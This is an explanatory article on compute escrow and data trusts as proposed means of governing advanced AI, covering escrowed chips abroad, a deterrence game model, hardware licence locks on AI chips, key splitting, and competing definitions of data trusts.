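# Compute escrow and data trusts for governing the transition to advanced AI

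## What compute escrow and data trusts are

Compute escrow and data trusts are two proposals for governing advanced AI by giving a third party control over something that AI developers need. In compute escrow, a state or company makes a promise about AI and deposits computing hardware, or the keys that let the hardware run, with a third party who can withhold it if the depositor breaks the promise. In a data trust, trustees hold rights over data and must use those rights to benefit the people or the public the data came from. The two ideas come from separate literatures. Writing on compute escrow is sparse, dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and describes no known working example. Data trusts entered British AI policy in 2017, and lawyers, researchers and data-policy organisations have debated and experimented with them since.

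### Compute, and why it is easier to withhold than data

Most current AI models are neural networks. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned. During training, a program runs the model over vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model on a new input, such as a user's question, is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough processing power can run the model.

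That processing power is what the field means by compute: mainly specialised AI chips, working together by the thousand in data centres. Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give a useful pair of figures from a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order obliged companies to notify the government of models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and to report any computing cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running flat out, would need $10^6$ seconds to reach the training threshold, or about twelve days. (Real clusters fall short of their maximum speed, so a real run would take longer.)

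A training run uses far more compute than a single inference, but popular models answer so many requests that inference accounted for most AI compute by 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. A custodian who could switch off a company's chips could therefore interrupt its current services as well as the training of its next model.

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI; the others are data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on four properties that matter to anyone trying to govern it:

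| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easily outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Low |
| How easily a holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| How easily anyone can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| How concentrated its supply is | High | Low | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, but the reasons behind the first column are physical. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it hard to hide, though not impossible, since some data centres are underground. Chips have published specifications, and an inspector can count them. Whoever physically holds a chip can shut out a remote user by unplugging the network cable or the power. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else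 can use the same capacity.

Supply is also concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. According to a summary of the same research by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a scheme aimed at them could exclude phones and games consoles.

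Unlike chips, data is easy to copy once it is public, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The same is true of algorithms. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A custodian who holds chips deprives the depositor of them, but holding a copy of a dataset deprives no one of the data if other copies are in circulation. A data trust therefore has to work through legal rights over the data, or through data that its holders have not yet released.

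Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and running a single copy of a model takes relatively little compute. A custodian holding chips in escrow would therefore have more power over large training runs and mass deployment than over one stolen copy of an existing model.

### Escrow and trust

Both proposals adapt old legal forms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. A familiar example is the deposit on a house. The buyer (the depositor) pays an escrow agent (the custodian) instead of the seller, and the contract lists the release conditions, which are the events that require the agent to give the money to one side or the other. If the sale goes through, the agent passes the deposit to the seller as part of the price. If the seller doesn't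 own the house, the buyer gets the money back. If the buyer walks away, the seller gets it. The agent only has to establish which of these events happened, not judge whether the house is worth the price.

In compute escrow, the deposit is AI chips or the keys needed to use them. In the version that Patell and Guest sketch, the depositor continues to use the chips over a network as long as it keeps its promise, unlike a house buyer, who can't use the deposit while it is in escrow.

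A trust separates control of property from the benefit of it. Suppose a grandmother leaves money for a child and names the child's aunt as trustee. The aunt becomes the legal owner and decides how to invest and spend the money, but she must do so for the child, who is the beneficiary. If she buys herself a car with the money, someone acting for the child can take her to court. She has a fiduciary duty, which is a legally enforceable duty to act loyally in another person's interest. Hardinges, in *Data trusts in 2020*, calls this the highest obligation one party can legally owe another. When it is applied to data, he takes it to involve impartiality, prudence, transparency and undivided loyalty.

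A trustee has to use judgement, while an escrow agent mostly doesn't. An escrow therefore depends heavily on a release condition that the custodian can check, whereas a trust depends more on who can appoint and remove the trustees. This distinction is less clear for AI. A foreign government that hosts another country's chips and has to decide whether that country has broken a promise would be exercising a good deal of judgement, even if the contract described the arrangement as an escrow.

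In some designs, hardware does part of the custodian's work. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden during computation, even from the owner of the machine. Remote attestation lets an enclave prove to an outside party which code it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code, signs it with that key and sends it to the outside party. The outside party checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program, which would differ if even one character of the code had changed. If both checks pass, the outside party can safely send its data or decryption keys to the enclave, provided that the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the signing key. Attestation does not show whether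 the agreed program is a good one. Enclaves are one way to build a data escrow, a technical system that runs approved computations on deposited data without handing the data over. Despite the name, a data escrow need not involve trustees or a fiduciary duty.

### Two different problems

Compute escrow is meant to make a promise about AI hard to break. Patell and Guest, of the AI policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worry that other states might attack the United States first if they came to believe it was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. The United States could promise never to use such power against another country's survival, but a government with aggressive aims would make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible only if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Escrow tries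 to make the promise credible by having someone else hold an asset that the state would lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest write about states, but a similar logic would apply to a company that promises to stop training if its models become too dangerous.

A data trust would give the people whose material is used to train AI models a representative with a duty of loyalty to them. These people currently have little say in how developers use their material and no automatic share in the proceeds. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers train the most advanced models on the writing and images of much of humanity, using clusters of chips that only a handful of firms and states can get. Publicly funded computing programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, address this unequal access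 to hardware by opening compute to a wider group of users.

Solving one of these problems would do little to solve the other. Two governments could use a compute escrow to bind each other tightly while giving no one else a say in the arrangement. A data trust could win good terms for millions of contributors without limiting how powerful a model the developer went on to build. An argument for one is therefore not necessarily an argument for the other, although both need a custodian the parties can trust.

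### How settled the terms are

"Compute escrow" has no standard definition, and it covers at least two designs. In one, the depositor places chips in another country as security for a promise. In the other, the chips stay in the depositor's country but need a digital key to operate, and other parties hold the key or a share of it. Sastry and colleagues list a design related to the second, multiparty control over risky training runs, among their options for enforcing AI rules. Another arrangement is the neutral data centre, a site that a third party controls and both sides of an agreement inspect and monitor.

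None of this is close to policy. Patell and Guest discuss escrow in a chapter on speculative mechanisms, which they say lie far outside what national security officials would normally consider. They think it very unlikely at present that the United States would give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should.

"Data trust", by contrast, has too many definitions. The term became popular with a review of the British AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) describe data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanges between organisations that hold data and organisations that want it for AI. Hall and Pesenti made clear that they did not mean legal trusts, writing that data trusts were "not legal entities or institutions, but rather a set of relationships"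 (quoted in Paprica, Sutherland and colleagues, *Essential Requirements for Establishing and Operating Data Trusts*, 2020).

A year later the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, took nearly the opposite position. The ODI's *Defining a data trust* defines one as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". In 2020, as Hardinges explains, the institute changed this to "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", because the first version did not state the duty of loyalty. In the same revision, it dropped the words "legal structure".

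That wording reflects a dispute about whether data can be trust property. The lawyers on the ODI's first pilots advised that it cannot be under existing law, and that trust law was therefore the wrong tool. The legal scholar Ben McFarlane replied in October 2019 that a trust could hold people's rights over data, such as those under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if it could not hold the data itself. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who proposed "bottom-up" trusts in which individuals pool their data rights, made a similar argument. The ODI decided not to wait for the dispute to be resolved, because it believed that companies, charities and other legal forms can also impose fiduciary duties. Hardinges cites the example of the National Trust, which looks after land and historic buildings in Britain and was incorporated by its founders as a not-for-profit company.

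Other definitions are looser. *Data Trusts*, a paper in the University of Southampton's collection, builds on Hall and Pesenti and treats a data trust as ethical, architectural and governance support for data processing within existing law. Paprica and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of fifteen Canadian organisations and initiatives, defined it as "a repeatable mechanism or approach" to sharing data, which need not be a legal entity. Software vendors have also used the label, in some cases for products that leave each member in control of its own data and give no decisions to a trustee.

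There has been some convergence since. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, proposed a definition in 2021 under which data producers pool their data or data rights and negotiate terms of use collectively, with oversight from independent trustees who owe fiduciary duties. Aapti and the Open Data Institute adopted it for a study that same year, and 

GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit* reports that 82% of survey respondents agreed with the definition of a data trust. Those who disagreed mostly wanted to know what "data producers" and "fiduciary duties" would mean in different settings. The stricter definition, which requires independent trustees and a duty of loyalty, is more useful because almost any well-run data-sharing agreement would meet the looser ones.

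### Why binding devices are under discussion now

AI developers can easily revise or limit their own commitments. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could make this change alone, and it had deposited nothing that it would forfeit by doing so.

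On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

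The main federal follow-up has been a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which President Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. An outside auditor could tell a company's board that its controls had failed, but none of the accord's four layers gives the auditor or any other outsider an asset to withhold.

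## AI chips placed abroad as security for a promise

The most direct way to give an outsider an asset to withhold is to put the data centre abroad. Patell and Guest sketch an arrangement in which the United States houses a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and uses them remotely for training or inference. If the United States breaks its promise not to threaten another country's survival, the host seizes or destroys the chips.

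The promise concerns a situation that may never arise. Some writers on AI expect the first country with systems that outperform people at most cognitive work to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way through every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, because the country would have to reduce the harm from a rival's retaliation to a level it could accept. But fear of such an advantage alone could provoke the early attack that escrow is meant to prevent.

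### Why a deposit might hold where a promise would not

Reassurance is difficult here because both the balance of power and a government's intentions may change. Patell and Guest call the change in power the power shift problem. A penalty that seems heavy today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied, and a country that dominates all the others need not care much what they think of it. The change in intentions is the type shift problem. A government may make its promise sincerely and then lose an election, or it may grow more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

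Scholars of international relations have long studied how a state can back its word with a costly signal, an action whose cost reveals what the state wants or changes what it will later have reason to do. The political scientist Kai Quek sorts these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards:

| | The state pays now | The state pays later |
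| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever it does afterwards | Sunk cost (building a military base abroad) | Installment cost (maintaining the base) |
| Depending on what it does afterwards | Reducible cost (building bomb shelters) | Tying hands (a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break) |

A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them up front and recovers some of the expense only if it goes to war, when the shelters reduce its losses. Building them therefore makes a threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse this example to explain escrow. A state that puts assets in escrow also bears a cost up front, but it gets the assets back by keeping the peace.

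They think the other signals would be less effective. An aggressive government would accept a sunk or installment cost because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, and that cost would no longer affect its later choice to use its advantage. Breaking a public promise can bring punishment, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and other states might no longer be able to punish anyone. The host of an escrow needs only to hold the chips and be willing to act, whether or not voters are angry or allies are strong.

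Patell and Guest model the argument as a game in their appendices (some symbols are changed here). State A chooses a deposit of value $m$. State B sees the deposit and decides whether to attack before A gains its advantage. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A may be aggressive or restrained, and only A knows which. Each side loses $c$ in a war. If A exploits its advantage, it gains $G$ if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained, while B loses $L$, which is larger than $c$. B would therefore rather fight now than be exploited later.

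| Outcome | Aggressive A | Restrained A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B attacks early | $-c-m$ | $-c-m$ | $-c$ |
| B holds off and A exploits its advantage | $G-m$ | $-m$ | $-L$ |
| B holds off and A keeps its promise | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The game can be solved by working backward from A's decision whether to keep its promise. Once an aggressive A has its advantage, breaking the promise yields $G-m$ and keeping it yields zero, so A keeps it if $m$ is at least as large as $G$. B can foresee this and has no reason to attack. A can foresee that a smaller deposit would lead to war, so it makes the full deposit whether it is aggressive or restrained. The peaceful outcome is possible if and only if $G \le m$.

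If the payment were a sunk cost, A would lose $m$ in the bottom row too. An aggressive A would then compare $G-m$ with $-m$ and exploit its advantage however much it had paid.

A public promise backed by A's reputation instead of chips produces the same condition, $G \le m$, where $m$ is now the damage to that reputation. The case for escrow therefore depends on a practical judgement that losing chips would hurt a dominant country more than losing its reputation would.

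Both kinds of A make the deposit, so B can't tell from it which kind it faces. B is safe because A would gain nothing by breaking its promise, whoever is in office. This makes a large enough deposit more robust to changes of government than Patell and Guest suggest in their appendix on type shifts. They suppose that a restrained A turns aggressive with probability $p$, which gives B an expected loss of $pL$ if it waits, so B waits only if $p \le c/L$. If exploitation would be ten times as bad for B as a war now, B would tolerate a probability of at most 10%. But this calculation assumes that an A that turns aggressive also breaks its promise, which it would not do if $m \ge G$. New leaders might still value domination at more than the deposit, and $p$ is better read as the probability that they do.

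### A data centre that neither side controls alone

Patell and Guest say little about who would guard the building. The earlier *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes a facility that could house the chips, although it is mainly about how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. A third country or an international institution would run this neutral data centre, but the two sides would share physical control of it, with layers of security checks, so that in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device in the building without asking the other.

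Harack and colleagues mainly envisage using the neutral machines to run one state's tests on another's model while keeping both the tests and the model's details secret. They also consider moving far larger workloads into such centres, including the training and everyday running of AI models, and see four advantages. Compliance checks could run on neighbouring machines, so models and data would never have to leave the building. The state doing the checking would probably trust the site more than one run by the state it was checking. A few large sites would be cheaper to monitor than many small ones. Finally, a state that left the agreement would lose some of its compute. Such an arrangement is effectively escrow, and Patell and Guest cite it as a similar idea.

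Harack and colleagues suggest that the participating states could gradually raise the share of their compute on neutral territory in lockstep. Each side would place a small amount there, check that the other had done the same, and then add more, so neither would have to start by risking a lot on the other's good faith. In Patell and Guest's version, only the United States deposits chips, to reassure everyone else.

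Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems, and giving two rivals access to the hardware would make those problems harder. These problems matter a good deal for escrow because a depositor that used the site for its best models would have to load their weights onto machines in another country. Even if the host let others guard the site, it could still limit which equipment and staff reached it and monitor the signals coming out, including internet traffic. A right to wipe the memory would help by letting the depositor erase its weights in a crisis while still forfeiting the chips. A right to destroy the machines would also deny the host the chips, though the depositor would lose them either way.

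### When the deposit comes back

A house buyer's deposit leaves escrow when the sale goes through. Patell and Guest point out that a similar end point would undermine a promise of peace. If the United States recovered its assets on a fixed date, or when AI reached an agreed level, it could wait until then and attack afterwards.

Their main answer is to let the depositor use its chips remotely while they are in escrow. The depositor may then be willing to leave them there indefinitely, in which case the agreement needs no return date. Money would not work this way, because a government that can spend its deposit has effectively got it back.

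An indefinite deposit does need upkeep. Chips wear out, and newer ones overtake them, so a depositor could run its deposit down simply by installing all its new chips at home. An agreement that fixed the deposit as a share of the country's total compute would close this gap, but the custodian would then need to know the total. (A later section deals with how inspectors might find compute that a state has not declared.)

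Alternatively, the host could return the deposit long after the United States reaches a particular stage of AI development. During that delay, other countries could negotiate over the future international order, or advance their own AI programmes and restore some balance of power. Patell and Guest think rivals might expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a temporary guarantee could be enough.

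### How large it must be

"What, exactly, is the price of peace?" ask Patell and Guest. A very large deposit would be politically difficult, and a small one would not deter an aggressive government. Their model gives the minimum as $m = G$, but it assumes that the depositor is certain to lose the chips if it breaks its promise. A rough condition that allows for doubt is

$$q \times s \times K > G$$

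where $q$ is the chance that the depositor would really forfeit the deposit, $s$ is the share of its compute that it has deposited, $K$ is the value to it of all its compute, and $G$ is its gain from breaking the promise. The figures below are invented for illustration, with money in billions of dollars.

| Chance of forfeiture ($q$) | Share deposited ($s$) | Value of all compute ($K$) | Expected loss | Gain from breaking the promise ($G$) | Does it deter? |
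| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 30% | 500 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 30% | 500 | 60 | 100 | No |
| 0.8 | 30% | 500 | 120 | 1,000 | No |
| 0.8 | 100% | 500 | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| 0.8 | 30% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Yes |

In the fourth row, the state has deposited every chip it owns but would still gain by breaking the promise, which illustrates the power shift problem. Because $s$ cannot exceed 100%, a depositor can raise its stake further only if compute becomes more valuable or it adds something else to the deposit.

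The same arithmetic shows a weakness in moving chips abroad gradually. Suppose a state like the one in the first row moves 5% of its compute to neutral territory each year. Each step adds 20 billion dollars to its expected loss from breaking the promise. After five years the expected loss is 100 billion dollars, which only equals the gain, so breaking the promise becomes a losing choice only with the sixth step. Until then, the deposit builds familiarity and goodwill but would not stop a government that had decided to cheat. If AI progress raised the gain faster than the deposit grew, the expected loss might never exceed the gain.

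Whether a deposit can keep pace depends largely on how $K$ changes. The relevant value is what the depositor would lose without the chips, which may differ greatly from what it paid for them. That value would rise if AI systems took over more skilled work while chips remained scarce, because each chip would do work that the depositor would otherwise have to pay people to do or leave undone. Chips could plausibly stay scarce for some years because so few companies can make advanced ones, and a state that forfeited a third of its stock could not quickly buy replacements. In the first row of the table, if the gain rose tenfold, the value of compute would have to rise a little more than eightfold for the same 30% deposit to deter.

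The gain from breaking the promise could also come to exceed the value of the deposit. Powerful AI might make chips much cheaper to manufacture, so that a state could replace a forfeited deposit at little cost. AI might also help a state invent weapons that work without further AI. Patell and Guest raise this possibility as a problem for attempts to restrict what AI systems can do, but it applies to escrow too, since a government that already has such weapons has less need of its chips. And some leaders may want domination for reasons that have little to do with wealth.

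The condition leaves out one effect that favours the depositor's rivals. If a state needed most of its compute to exploit its advantage, for example to run AI systems throughout a long campaign, losing the deposit would also reduce what it could gain. A deposit large enough to make the campaign impossible would physically restrain the state, however much its leaders valued winning.

Patell and Guest tentatively suggest two ways to keep the deposit effective. It could grow with the American economy, or it could consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

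They also argue that full deterrence may be unnecessary. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would want to use it. To continue the earlier example, suppose B would go to war now rather than accept more than a 10% chance of being exploited. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that A will reach it first, B will hold off as long as it thinks the chance that A would exploit the advantage is 40% or less. A deposit that would deter many possible American governments, though not the most aggressive, might bring B's estimate down to 40% or less.

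### Whether the depositor could take it back

A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might be strong enough to retrieve its chips. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else. The United States would then have to strike its adversary and the escrow site at the same time, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

That is only a partial answer, as they acknowledge. A state with much better AI than everyone else might disable the host's means of destroying the chips, or act so covertly that the host noticed too late. In either case, $q$ would fall as the gain from cheating rose. The second row of the table shows that halving the chance of forfeiture is enough to stop a previously effective deposit from deterring cheating.

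If the chips were divided among several host countries, an attacker would have to strike more sites at once. Another option is to automate the decision instead of leaving it to the host. Patell and Guest discuss automatic degradation, in which a mechanism locks or destroys a state's key assets when it detects that the state has launched a first strike. They compare this to an escrow in which the mechanism itself is the third party. Diplomatic concerns would not delay the mechanism, but an adversary could try to trigger it with false evidence of an attack. A state with more to lose would want greater certainty that nobody could do this.

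### A host that wants the chips

The host might break the agreement even if the depositor keeps it. Harack and colleagues note that foreign staff can guard a site much as they guard an embassy, but the host can always take it by force, and designers of such a scheme have to assume this could happen.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examined a commercial version of the problem: how trading partners can use "hostages", valuable things that one party puts at risk, to support an exchange that neither would otherwise trust. Williamson observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A machine tool that makes parts for a single customer is one such investment, since it has little value outside that relationship.

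AI chips are not specialised in this sense. A chip that trains models for the United States can also train them for its host, if the host has electricity, software and competent staff. The ideal hostage is valuable only to the party that gives it. If the holder values it too, the holder has a reason to keep it even when the other side has done everything it promised, and to claim a breach that never happened. The depositor can foresee this and may refuse to deposit much.

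This difficulty is arguably more serious than any of the three that Patell and Guest list, because it worsens as the others improve. A deposit still deters cheating only if compute becomes more valuable as the gains from cheating grow, but chips that are worth more to the depositor will usually be worth more to the host too. The chips held by the host are worth 150 billion dollars to their owner in the first row of the table and 1,500 billion in the last.

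Harack and colleagues discuss neutral data centres that carry out compliance checks. Apart from the risk to secret information, they see no reason to think that such a centre would give its host much diplomatic or military power, and they suggest using several countries so that no single host could threaten to shut the service down. Their reassurance does not extend to a site that holds a third of a great power's AI chips.

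One remedy is to require the host to destroy forfeited chips rather than keep them. The host would then gain no hardware from a false accusation, although a host prepared to seize the site by force could ignore this rule too. The injured country would also receive no compensation, whereas chips handed over to it might have helped it recover or catch up. Another remedy is to build the chips so that they stop working without a licence key that someone else holds, which would make them useless to a thief.

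Rivals could also hold each other's chips, so that each side could answer a seizure with one of its own. This seems to fit Williamson's description of credible commitments as involving reciprocal acts, but a swap would deter countries from breaking the agreement only if the holders destroyed the chips or could not use them. If each country held $150 billion worth of the other's chips when the agreement collapsed, and both kept what they held, each would end up with about as much compute as before and neither would be penalized. Having a third country host the chips would avoid this problem, provided that it could resist seizing them itself.

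### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Current AI diplomacy between the United States and China involves no deposit. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese government announced the same arrangements but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

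Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

On 11 November the United States and China were still setting up the channel, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying that the United States had established the dialogue with China. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

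None of this is escrow, because neither country has handed chips, keys or money to a custodian, and neither would forfeit anything by walking away. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, statements that prove little because making them requires no sacrifice. They do see some value in regular meetings, which give each side fresh evidence about whether the other's aims are changing and provide a place to negotiate and monitor more demanding commitments. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, was less hopeful, saying in remarks that VOA reported that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

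## Licence keys held by others

In the second form of compute escrow, the chips stay in the depositor's own data centres and the custodian holds only the keys used to sign the licences they need to run. The custodian therefore can't use the chips for itself, as a country hosting them could. If the depositor breaks its promise, the custodian stops signing licences and the chips stop working. The custodian can reverse this penalty by signing again once the dispute is over, whereas a host that has destroyed the chips can't restore them.

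"Licence" here means a digital file that the chip reads, not an export licence. Commercial products already use the idea, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives two examples. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, checks the signature on the machine's firmware (the low-level software that starts it) and stops the machine from starting if the signature is wrong. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. A state that has just broken a promise about AI would have reason to spend a fortune on breaking such a lock, whereas few commercial customers do.

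### From request to expiry

In the design that Petrie (2025) sets out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the exchange between chip and key holder runs as follows:

1. The chip generates a large random number and sends it to the key holder, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the key holder approves, it signs that number with a private key, which it stores securely away from the chip. The signed number is the licence.
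3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. A public key can check signatures but can't make them, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret that would help someone forge a licence.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

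The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips each contained 10,000 of these locks, and every lock got two licences a day for five years, the key holders would sign about $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ numbers. Each number has 128 binary digits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, so the chance that a new request matches any earlier licence is around $10^{-25}$.

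A chip that starts with no allowance and needs regular topping up will stop by default, without anyone sending it an "off" signal. Petrie points out that such a signal might never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

How long a licence lasts determines how much computing a cheat can do before the chips stop. Petrie suggests licences that last days, which is long enough to repair a broken connection or even carry new licences in by hand on a storage device. Licences that last months would be much riskier. The cluster in the opening section would need about twelve days for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, so an owner with a fresh three-month licence could break the agreement and still finish seven such runs.

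### A guard beside the chip, or locks throughout it

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting a second processor next to each AI chip. All the chip's instructions and data pass through this "guarantee processor". A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that the device uses to prove its claims. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

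Because the guarantee processor can observe the work, its rules can be selective. It could let ordinary jobs run freely and demand a licence only for computations above some size, or require several states to approve a large new training run. The owner might set the rules, or a group of states might. The processor would also need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if one failed to arrive. (The interval is adjustable, and the arithmetic above suggests that an escrow would need a much shorter one.)

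Petrie's embedded off-switch, published in September 2025, is cruder and probably harder to remove. It places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the AI chip itself. Each block checks its own licences and controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Attackers usually need to find only one hole in a system, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the operations those blocks control.

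The blocks take up little space. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which has about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that gives

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{400 \text{ million}}{80 \text{ billion}} = 0.5\%$$

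Petrie treats this as roughly the share of the chip's area. Fitting the blocks into the layout may be a bigger problem. A faulty block could also stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

| | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Embedded off-switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the lock is | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip | Thousands of circuits inside the chip |
| What it can control | Particular kinds or sizes of computation | Whether the chip runs at all |
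| Main defence against tampering | The enclosure detects an intrusion and wipes its secrets | An attacker must defeat most of the blocks |
| Can it go on existing chips? | Possibly | No |

A manufacturer could combine a guarantee processor with the blocks, since the processor can distinguish a training run from a chatbot and the blocks would remain in place if someone got past the enclosure. Petrie also suggests that later blocks might license particular models or workloads.

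How secure the licensing must be depends on the adversary. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a state from openly unlocking chips it holds is more ambitious, and this is the case that matters for compute escrow between countries. A great power could try to tamper with the chips physically, exploit undisclosed flaws in the cryptography or interfere with manufacturing. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that no single discovery defeats them all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates licensing built on existing commercial security hardware as feasible in the near term, but says a version that can resist determined adversaries still needs research and development. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant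 of their own proposal is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### Where the licensing system sits

Someone has to run the computers that receive requests and sign licences. Harack and colleagues consider placing this system with the state that made the promise, with the state that checks it, or across several parties. The choice largely determines what the depositor would lose by leaving the agreement.

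If the system is on the depositor's territory, the depositor can leave the arrangement and lose little. It can expel the foreign staff, take over the signing machines and issue its own licences. The chance of forfeiture, $q$, in the earlier condition for deterrence, $q \times s \times K > G$, is then close to zero, so it hardly matters how many chips have locks. Expelling the staff would at least warn the other side.

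If the other side runs the system, leaving is very expensive, because the share of compute at stake, $s$, could approach 100% without any chips crossing a border. For the state in the first row of the earlier table, locks on all its chips would raise the expected loss from $120 billion to $400 billion. But the depositor would also have given a rival the power to switch off the chips that hospitals, banks and army units rely on, even in an unrelated dispute.

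Distributing the system among several key holders makes leaving moderately difficult. The depositor would lose its compute unless it could persuade, bribe or coerce enough of the other key holders to keep signing.

### Splitting the key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret among several people in 1979. To illustrate it with tiny numbers, suppose the key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as $y = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) or (5, 72). Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type. The first three holders can find where it crosses the axis by calculating $3 \times 12 - 3 \times 21 + 34 = 7$. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two of the points, so two holders can't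 tell which is the right one. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two holders learn nothing at all about the key.)

If the key were reassembled on one machine, whoever controlled that machine would have the key. A better design for an off-switch would have the holders sign separately. For example, the chip could store five public keys and run only when three of the five holders had signed its request.

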